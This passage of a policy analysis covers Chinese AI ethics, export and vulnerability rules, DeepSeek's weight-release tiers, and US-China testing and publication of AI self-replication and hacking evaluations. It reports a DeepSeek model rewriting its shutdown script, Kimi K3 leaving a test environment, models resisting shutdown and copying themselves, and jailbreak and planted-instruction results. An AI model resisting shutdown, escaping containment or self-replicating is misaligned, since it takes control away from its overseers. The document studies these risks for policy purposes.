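If a company's framework stops requiring a replication test before release, a law that enforces the framework will not restore the requirement. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a large developer must still address that danger, but it can choose a different test. The SAFE AI draft would let the government set the safety standards instead, and officials could then require a replication test before release.

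## Which Chinese rules reach AI capability tests?

China comes closer than the United States, the European Union or Britain to requiring permission for a dangerous capability test. Since April 2026, researchers in China have needed an ethics committee's approval before starting AI work that could endanger people or public order. A draft export catalogue might restrict the first release of some test software, and rules from 2021 limit what people in China may publish about software flaws. Neither the ethics measures nor the 2021 rules mention self-replication, so how they affect self-replication tests depends on interpretation. They do not apply to a foreign team that tests a downloaded Chinese model outside China.

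| Rule | Who must comply | Tests of a downloaded model | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics measures, 2026 | Anyone in China whose AI research poses ethical risks | Probably need a committee's approval, and sometimes a second review | No express power over papers |
| Draft export catalogue, 2026 | Anyone sending listed technology out of China | No effect on running the test | May cover the first release of a hacking harness |
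| Vulnerability rules, 2021 | Anyone in China who finds or publishes software flaws | Apply if the model finds a real flaw | Delay most details until a fix exists, and ban some tools |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, 2026 | DeepSeek | No duties for outsiders | Determines which weights outsiders can download |

### Ethics approval before the experiment

Ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adopted the trial measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. The departments published the measures in early April, with immediate effect. The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, regardless of who funds the work.

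Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up an AI ethics committee. Some of the details come from China's general research ethics rules of 2023, which require a committee if the research involves ethically sensitive areas. An organisation without a suitable committee can use a service centre supervised by the authorities, and a researcher with no employer must use one. Chinese biosecurity law is stricter with individuals, barring them from riskier biotechnology research.

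Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, sets out the procedure:

1. The project leader submits a research plan, a risk assessment with emergency measures, and a written promise to follow the ethics rules. The plan must describe the algorithms, data, testing methods and any software the project will produce.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and how to review it. A full review needs a meeting of at least five members. Two members can handle the case if the risks are no greater than those of daily life.
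3. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, approves it with changes or rejects it. It can take longer over complex cases. The applicant has three working days to appeal.
4. If the project is on a special list, government-appointed experts check the committee's opinion and reply within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision.
5. The committee generally reviews approved work again at least once a year, or every six months for listed projects, and can suspend or end it.

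A listed project could therefore wait 60 days after the committee accepts the application, even if nobody asks for an extension. The measures provide for reviews within 72 hours only in urgent circumstances, such as public emergencies.

The project leader must promptly tell the committee about any change in the risks. If a model unexpectedly copied itself to a machine outside the test, for example, the leader would have to report it, and the committee could stop the work. The American duty to report an unexpectedly dangerous virus experiment is similar, but it sets a 24-hour deadline.

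The measures set no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out. Officials would have to use existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information, and science and technology. A team that skipped the review but didn't break into any systems or misuse data would mainly face the science and technology law, which lets authorities recover public research money and temporarily bar offenders from publicly funded projects. Those penalties are a serious threat to a university professor, but less so to a company that pays for its own research.

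Practice may also vary between provinces. In May the industry ministry started a pilot programme in regions that already host national AI development zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Provincial authorities organise the second review for most private companies, while universities run by central ministries apply to those ministries for it.

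### Is a self-replication test on the special list?

The list has three entries. One covers systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. Another covers systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The third covers the development of highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health. Only the third might plausibly include a self-replication test.

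There is a good case that the entry covers Palisade's work. In its longest experiment, the models chose every step for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human involvement, which is highly autonomous by any ordinary standard. The Chinese word for "safety" in the entry, *anquan*, also means "security", so a test that breaks into computers arguably involves the kind of risk the entry covers. 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the official explanation of the measures, uses a term for "research and development" in its wording of the entry, so a system need not be intended for the market to be covered.

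The phrase "decision-making systems for situations" supports the opposite reading, because it suggests products with an intended use, such as driverless cars or software that chooses medical treatment. A self-replication test has no use beyond the measurement. A tester who downloads a finished model also has not developed it. China's Personal Information Protection Law uses "automated decision-making" in a narrower sense, for programs that assess people's habits, finances or health and then make decisions based on the assessment. The ethics measures do not adopt that definition, but a lawyer could use it to argue that the entry was never meant to cover computer agents.

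Whether the entry covers a capability test should probably depend on what the researchers build. If they run an existing model with ordinary tools, they develop very little, and the narrower reading fits better. If they write a harness that lets the model attack computers for hours, or retrain the model to do so, they have developed a highly autonomous system for a dangerous setting. The industry and science ministries could settle the question by adding replication to the list, which they may change at any time. The existing entry dates from the 2023 rules, which were already in force when the Fudan researchers published their first self-replication paper in December 2024.

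A test that doesn't need the second review would probably still need the first, because the general scope includes any AI research that may threaten public order. Research on a model that can spread across computers fits that description fairly easily.

The measures do not expressly give committees power over papers. Committees consider whether researchers reasonably disclose a system's purpose, operation and potential risks, which if anything favours publication. However, a committee can approve a project on condition that its plan is changed, and the plan must list the software the project will produce. The committee could therefore require a team to keep its test harness private even before the team has written it. American agencies can get similar control over a gain-of-function project through its mitigation plan, but only if they fund the work.

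### The export proposals of October 2026

In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 version, describes the catalogue as one of three major documents that list China's export controls.

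Two of the proposed AI entries are close to capability testing. One would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

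Across all three fields, 14 entries are prohibitions and 26 are restrictions. An exporter can get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a prohibited one.

The proposal would apply only when a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface would not. A foreign team could therefore still test the model that way.

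Some of the announcement already applies. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before sending any of the 40 technologies abroad, including exports they had begun but not finished. The duty covers transfers of ownership to foreigners, licences for use abroad, changes to foreign control, and other cases the ministry specifies. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

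The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty remains in place and the treatment of each technology could still change.

### Does a first publication need a licence?

The draft excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Anyone in China could therefore send a colleague abroad a test harness that was on a public website. But the word "already" makes it unclear whether the exclusion covers first publication, and the European exclusion was unclear in the same way for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

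The draft largely solves this for software and weights with automatic licences. The spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify, and that exporters could in most cases proceed as soon as they filed. This means a first open release counts as an export, since it would otherwise need no licence. A Chinese developer that posts a model containing restricted technology would have to file, but could expect approval almost at once.

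It is less certain how officials would treat papers. The spokesperson's examples of exports that qualify for automatic licences include joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards, but not the first publication of a paper. The list is open-ended, so officials could treat papers the same way, and they would have little reason to be stricter with a written account than with working software.

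Suppose that a team in Shanghai built a harness that let a model write malicious code and keep changing it to avoid detection. If the harness met the catalogue's technical definition of a prohibited technology, the team could not get any kind of licence to post it on a foreign website. The team could argue that the technology was already public if a foreign group had released something equivalent. Palisade's release in May 2026 could support that argument for a similar harness, but not for a new technique.

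The success rates from the same test could probably be published freely, because a count of successful runs does not give anyone the technology. The draft would apply mainly to methods and software that transfer a listed ability.

The temporary registration rules seem to be written for commercial deals. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, and a researcher who posts a free download has no particular recipient and no price. But an open-source licence allows people abroad to use the technology, which is one of the situations that require registration. A cautious university lawyer might therefore tell a team to register, even if the ministry never intended to collect such filings.

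The whole catalogue concerns transfers out of China, so it would not restrict an American team that downloaded Qwen, tested it in California and published everything.

### Rules on publishing software flaws

A model that can break into computers may find a previously unknown flaw. China's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, in effect since September 2021, govern how such flaws are handled. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a flaw in someone else's product are encouraged, but not required, to tell the government.

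Anyone who wants to publish a flaw must generally wait until the manufacturer has a fix. If the finder thinks earlier publication is necessary, the finder and the manufacturer must assess the matter together and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess it again. The rules also prohibit:

- publishing details of flaws in networks and systems that organisations are currently using;
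- publishing or supplying tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security;
- giving undisclosed flaws to anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer.

These rules control publication much more directly than the ethics measures do, but most self-replication tests would fall outside them. Palisade planted known types of flaw in machines it had prepared, so its paper revealed no weakness in anyone's product. If a model instead discovered a new flaw in current commercial software, the run records would contain the details, and a Chinese team could not publish those records until the manufacturer had fixed the flaw.

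The ban on tools is harder to apply to a harness. A package of prompts and programs built only to take over servers looks more like a tool made for attacks than a general coding agent does, because the agent has many uses. Chinese criminal law separately punishes supplying programs designed for breaking into computers. As in Britain, releasing a harness with legitimate uses is legally safer than releasing one built only for attacks.

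The ban on telling foreigners about unfixed flaws also obstructs a common compromise, in which researchers withhold sensitive details from the public but share them with vetted colleagues. A Chinese team could report an unfixed flaw to the foreign company that made the product, but not to a foreign university or government institute.

The government has pressured companies beyond the text of the rules. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. Chinese media reported that the industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because it had not informed the ministry promptly. The suspension gives researchers reason to doubt that reporting to the government is optional.

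### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

None of these rules sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. DeepSeek set one for itself on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication. The company approves online services and downloadable weights separately, so it may approve a model for one but not the other.

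ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains how the company compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It makes the comparison separately in each risk area and assigns one of three tiers:

- **L1:** The new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedure.
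- **L2:** It matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, consider a gradual release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** It matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve.

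The invented scores below show how this would work for one model. The loss-of-control score is the share of runs in which the model makes a working copy of itself.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New DeepSeek model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50% | 75% | 60% | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 60% | 80% | 55% | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40% | 55% | 35% | L1 |
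| Loss of control | 30% | 70% | 72% | L3 |

The new model scores lower than the closed one on average and in three of the four areas, but its weights would still face the strictest test because of the fourth. DeepSeek could offer the model online, subject to the separate approval, while it decided whether to release the weights. If the remaining risk was unacceptable, it could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

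If DeepSeek retrained the model and its replication score fell to 45%, the model would be L2 for loss of control. If a competitor then released an open-weight model that scored 50%, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 in that area without having become any safer. This makes some sense, because a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available to everyone. But it makes DeepSeek's caution depend on its least cautious competitor. A series of L2 releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could also raise the standard of comparison without any one of them looking like a large step.

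DeepSeek's real decisions would be less mechanical than this example, since the company relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits. It also has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Future releases will come with a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, so outsiders will learn its conclusion but may not be able to check it. Independent capability tests are the obvious way to check.

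### Testing without the filters

Before DeepSeek releases any model openly, it will test the model without the safety filters that protect its online service, because those filters run on the company's servers and do not come with the download. About a week before the policy appeared, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews gives the rate as 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them, so an evaluation of the online service alone would have missed most of the behaviour.

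Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model, as OpenAI did in its test of gpt-oss, so a test that only removes the filters does not reproduce everything someone misusing the model could do.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The 2023 research ethics rules also require at least seven members, and the committee has the name that the 2026 measures prescribe. DeepSeek probably added the job of approving releases to a committee that the law required.

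DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which should help. But most of the people who make the final decision work for the company and would share in the cost of a delay. The policy is also an internal framework that DeepSeek can change. In that report, Liu doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

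### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

The government could make DeepSeek's limits compulsory or impose stricter ones. Observers disagree about whether it wants to do either. Some took President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 as a firm commitment to open models, because he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into Xi's line about "open source and openness". The phrase was already in China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. Xi's next point was about risk and control, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), which Webster co-wrote, had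 already warned in December 2025 that continued government support for open models was not guaranteed.

Officials clearly have the power to stop a release. Because powerful Chinese models keep appearing, Webster infers that the government has not yet considered one too dangerous. Open models also benefit China. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and engineers to young companies, and undercut the expensive services of American competitors. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so they also benefit when users run the models on their own hardware.

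Other analysts expect Beijing to become stricter as models improve. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might conclude, as the United States has, that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change the government's mind, because people in China use the internet under identity checks and surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is much more likely to change it. If he is right, tests of hacking and self-replication would be politically important, since they could provide the first strong evidence of such a threat.

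The export proposals fit both views. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) recounts a July *Financial Times* report that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls. The draft that followed was less strict on open models than that report suggested, because it provides for automatic licences and excludes published technology. This is the best recent evidence that Beijing wants releases to continue. But the draft would also treat posting certain models as an export that needs a licence, and the government could later decide to review applications instead of approving them automatically.

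## How does US-China rivalry affect who tests and who publishes?

Rivalry gives the United States and China a reason to test each other's AI models and publicise the weaknesses. Testing is easier for Americans, because the leading Chinese models are mostly downloadable and the leading American ones are mostly closed. Rivalry also weakens the case for withholding results, since a team in the other country may publish the same ones. Withholding them in one country can still help if others would need months to reproduce the work. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, but neither commitment mentions publishing tests.

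### Who can test whose models

The Chinese group at Fudan University first tested self-replication on Meta's Llama, an American model, and Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese one. The American group Palisade Research later tested Qwen as well. Qwen copied itself more often than Llama in the Fudan trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Palisade's study, so each group found the highest rate in a model from its own country. That is some reason to believe these researchers were not just trying to embarrass a rival.

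American and Chinese researchers have unequal access to each other's models. An American student can download Kimi or DeepSeek and retrain it, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory still included some of those companies' models in their replication study, but only the versions sold to the public. Most of the outside groups that American companies allow to examine unreleased models are American or British. Published evidence will therefore tend to be more detailed for Chinese models than for American ones, whichever are more dangerous.

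The American government tests Chinese models as a matter of policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The plan also directs CAISI to assess international competition in AI. After DeepSeek, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

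### The American verdicts on DeepSeek

In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

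The planted instructions are a danger to any company that builds a product on DeepSeek. The 94% figure is less informative about deliberate misuse, because a malicious user can remove the safeguards from any downloaded model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the comparison.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The release mentions no matching test for American official narratives and no test for self-replication. It opens with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

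The next evaluation of DeepSeek was more careful. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own benchmark scores made it look level with models only two months old. The two used different benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst, and it included two whose tasks had not leaked into training data. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

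CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

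The eight-month gap is an average over five fields, and the gap varied widely between them. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32% on hacking challenges, against 71%. The hacking scores are more relevant to hacking risk than the average is.

CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its 2025 comparison, an American model had cost less. Its decision to publish the newer result suggests that it was not only trying to discredit DeepSeek.

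### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in between and published their findings on 23 July, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests:

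| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks | 32% overall; none of 41 reached the most severe outcome | 24% overall | On average, 20 of 41 reached the most severe outcome |
| Attacking a simulated company network in 32 steps | Step 17 on average; completed in 1 of 10 attempts | Step 11 on average | Step 28.5 on average; the best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

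A model about to become downloadable completed the simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, but it shows that the model could attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

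The evaluators called the work preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, and the model's overall hacking score came from the browser benchmark alone. They did not report on biology, self-replication or any other risk outside hacking. They also did not name the leading American models in the text.

In the comparison with Kimi K3, the evaluators switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so those scores describe versions that the public cannot use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal could have found it more useful even though it was the weaker model. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

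Assessments like this go out of date quickly, and any reassurance from Kimi K3's low ranking in July lasted only a few months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The institute thinks the lag between open and closed models has held roughly steady since July, so closed models have also improved.

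### Chinese tests and a shared risk framework

The best-known Chinese tests come from universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones in each area of risk. A developer may deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

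When the laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models, it found none over a red line. For self-replication, most were in the green zone and a few reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Seven months earlier, the Fudan group, also in Shanghai, had announced in the title of its paper that AI had already passed the "self-replicating red line". The two groups used different tests and thresholds, so a reader could be alarmed or reassured about models of similar ability depending on which paper they read.

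Concordia AI also runs a public platform that compares dozens of Chinese, American and European models on hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its index combines a model's abilities with the strength of its safeguards, which suits an online service but understates the risk from open weights. Both Chinese and American groups have reported that some models resist being shut down during tests.

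### One test, several uses

Two accurate news reports on Kimi K3 used the same document to make different points. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the ranking and gave overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi and 76.2% on average for the unnamed American models. TechInformed's headline was about the completed attack.

The completed attack is the safety finding, because it shows people who run small networks what a downloadable model can do to them. The ranking is closer to a product review that would interest a customer or an investor. The existence of an even better attacker doesn't make a hospital with poor security any safer. Publishing the assessment also signalled to Moonshot, Beijing and allied governments that American and British officials could examine a major Chinese model within a week of its release.

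A safety finding needs an absolute result, such as the number of attacks the model completed, and the test conditions. Comparisons are more trustworthy if the evaluators name the models from their own country, run them under the same settings and choose the tests beforehand. Results that favour the rival are also a good sign that a comparison is fair. Advice about whose products to buy, such as Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek, goes beyond a safety finding even if the tests behind it are sound.

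Models from both countries may also share the same failure. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported an American security firm's finding that Kimi K3 had left a test environment, but noted similar cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Focusing on national rivalry can draw attention away from such shared problems. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models others should use, when the more important news was what a model had done.

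### If only one country holds back

Suppose an American team and a Chinese team are each building a harness that lets a downloaded model copy itself onto other people's machines. Each government can permit or restrict publication of its own team's harness.

| | China restricts | China permits |
|---|---|---|
| United States restricts | Misusers have to build a harness themselves. So do defenders and researchers elsewhere, and outsiders cannot check either team's results. | Anyone can use the Chinese harness. American restraint delays misuse only until the Chinese team publishes. |
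| United States permits | Anyone can use the American harness, including people in China. Chinese restraint delays misuse only until the American team publishes. | Misusers get whichever harness appears first. Defenders get both, and researchers can check each team's results. |

A government that restricts publication of dangerous capability tests gives up little military advantage, because it can let the research continue and use the results itself. It also has a selfish reason for restraint, since criminals could use a published American test harness against American hospitals. The comparison with an arms race, in which neither side wants to be the only one to hold back, is therefore misleading. The stronger temptation for governments is to publish findings that embarrass the rival and keep quiet about similar problems at home.

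If one country restricts publication, it delays misuse until the earliest of three events: a misuser rebuilds the harness, a team in the other country publishes an equivalent, or someone releases a model good enough to need only an ordinary harness. If these would take six, two and nine months respectively, a US restriction alone would delay misuse by two months. That delay would be useful if cloud companies need one month to learn to detect the copying, but much less useful if they need a year. If China also restricted publication, the delay would rise by four months, to six.

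If someone planning misuse could rebuild the test harness in a weekend, withholding it would delay them by only a weekend, even if both governments agreed to withhold it. Withholding by one country also protects nobody if a team in the other has already published.

An American ban on publishing even headline results would mainly deprive defenders of warnings. It would also remove many of the independent checks on Chinese models, since American groups do much of that testing.

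The current rules on publishing a hacking harness are closest to the lower left of the table. American law generally lets a privately funded team post one publicly, as Palisade did, while China's ethics reviews and draft export catalogue could keep one from being published. But no Chinese authority is known to have used these rules to stop the publication of a self-replication test.

### What scientists have agreed

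Chinese and Western scientists set out "red lines" for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...".

It is debatable whether models have since crossed this line. In the Fudan and Palisade tests, people told the models to replicate, which was a form of approval, but did not help them once a run had begun. The models therefore crossed the line if a permissible copy needs both approval and assistance, but not if approval is enough. The statement also asks developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines, which they can hardly do without dangerous capability tests. It does not bind any company or government.

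Biologists had reached a similar agreement in 2021, when Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, produced the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The guidelines are ten principles that institutions can use to write codes of conduct. One is that scientists should weigh the benefits of spreading their findings against the harm that misuse could do. Chinese and American experts agreed on this when relations between their governments were poor.

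The agreement was possible partly because the principles are so general. Both sides in the bird flu dispute could have accepted this principle and still disagreed about whether to publish the papers. The American ban on funding life-science research in countries of concern shows that the guidelines also did not protect scientific exchange from politics.

### What the governments put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published an analysis that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialists were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

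The written commitments on AI came from the September meeting in Washington. Each government published its own text, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that there was no joint treaty or other formal agreement on AI. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain the same two commitments: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

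The White House announced that both sides would say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version of the text says "AI". A more serious gap is that the American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

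If a model escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese hospital, the United States would presumably have to report it. It is much less clear whether China would have to report that one of its universities had found a downloadable model able to copy itself. If it did not, American officials would learn of the finding when the university published it.

Everything else comes from officials' statements. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a prepared speech that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the remark most relevant to capability tests, but it is only an expectation and doesn't specify which practices he meant.

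At the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House recorded the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

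### Should the two governments share test methods?

Shared methods would make the two countries' results comparable. The developer and CAISI disagreed over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months or eight months behind because they had used different benchmarks. The incident channel would also work better if both sides defined self-replication and loss of control the same way. Advice on containing tests is another obvious thing to exchange, since neither government would benefit if a model escaped from a bad sandbox in the other country.

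CAISI's work with the British institute on Kimi K3 shows that two governments can evaluate a model together. A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July to continue outlining best practice, according to AISI. China was not a founding member of the network.

The case against sharing is strongest for the test materials themselves. A harness that attacks a simulated network may also work on a real one. Private benchmarks lose their value if developers can train on them, and CAISI relied on such benchmarks to show that DeepSeek's own scores were too favourable. A government's tests also reveal which weaknesses it knows how to find, which helps a rival's intelligence service. Existing law also hinders sharing, since Chinese rules restrict sending details of undisclosed software flaws abroad and American controls on intrusion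 tools are tighter for China.

Some American officials object on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but has said that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and AsiaOne quotes him linking those models to cyberattacks. Officials who see the other country's models as a threat will be reluctant to help its testers.

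Most of these objections do not apply to definitions and counting rules. Without exchanging any software, the two governments could agree on what counts as a working copy, how many attempts to make and whether to include refusals. Such choices matter, as Palisade's figure for the same Qwen model was either 7% or 19% depending on them. Either government could still run a weak test under the agreed rules and report a reassuring number. The other could repeat the test if the model was downloadable, but would have to trust the reported number if the model was closed.

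## Who should be allowed to publish which parts of a test?

Anyone who tests a downloaded model should normally be free to publish the result and enough of the method for others to judge it. The case for restriction is stronger for test software that others would need months to rebuild, and for models that researchers have retrained to be more dangerous. Sharing these with vetted people is usually better than releasing them to everyone or keeping them completely secret. If governments license the most dangerous experiments, they should decide based on how well the testers can contain the model, not on who the testers are or which company they criticise.

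### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the public gets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Every layer the authors choose to release | Courts, if someone breaks an existing law |
| Withheld software | The result and a general account of the method | Authors, universities and journals |
| Early notice | Some or all layers, after a delay | Authors by custom, or a government by law |
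| Licensed testing | Whatever the licence permits | A regulator or ethics committee |
| International custody | The result and general method, while a central body holds the rest | The governments that set up the body |

Air and colleagues openly published Palisade's self-replication study, which included more than 1,000 runs. Pan and colleagues at Fudan called for developers to be more transparent about how they test for dangerous abilities.

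Openness is valuable partly because researchers in this field rarely check each other's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten AI alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external attack on the main claim of any of them. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is small enough that the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. But replication will be even rarer if authors keep their software private.

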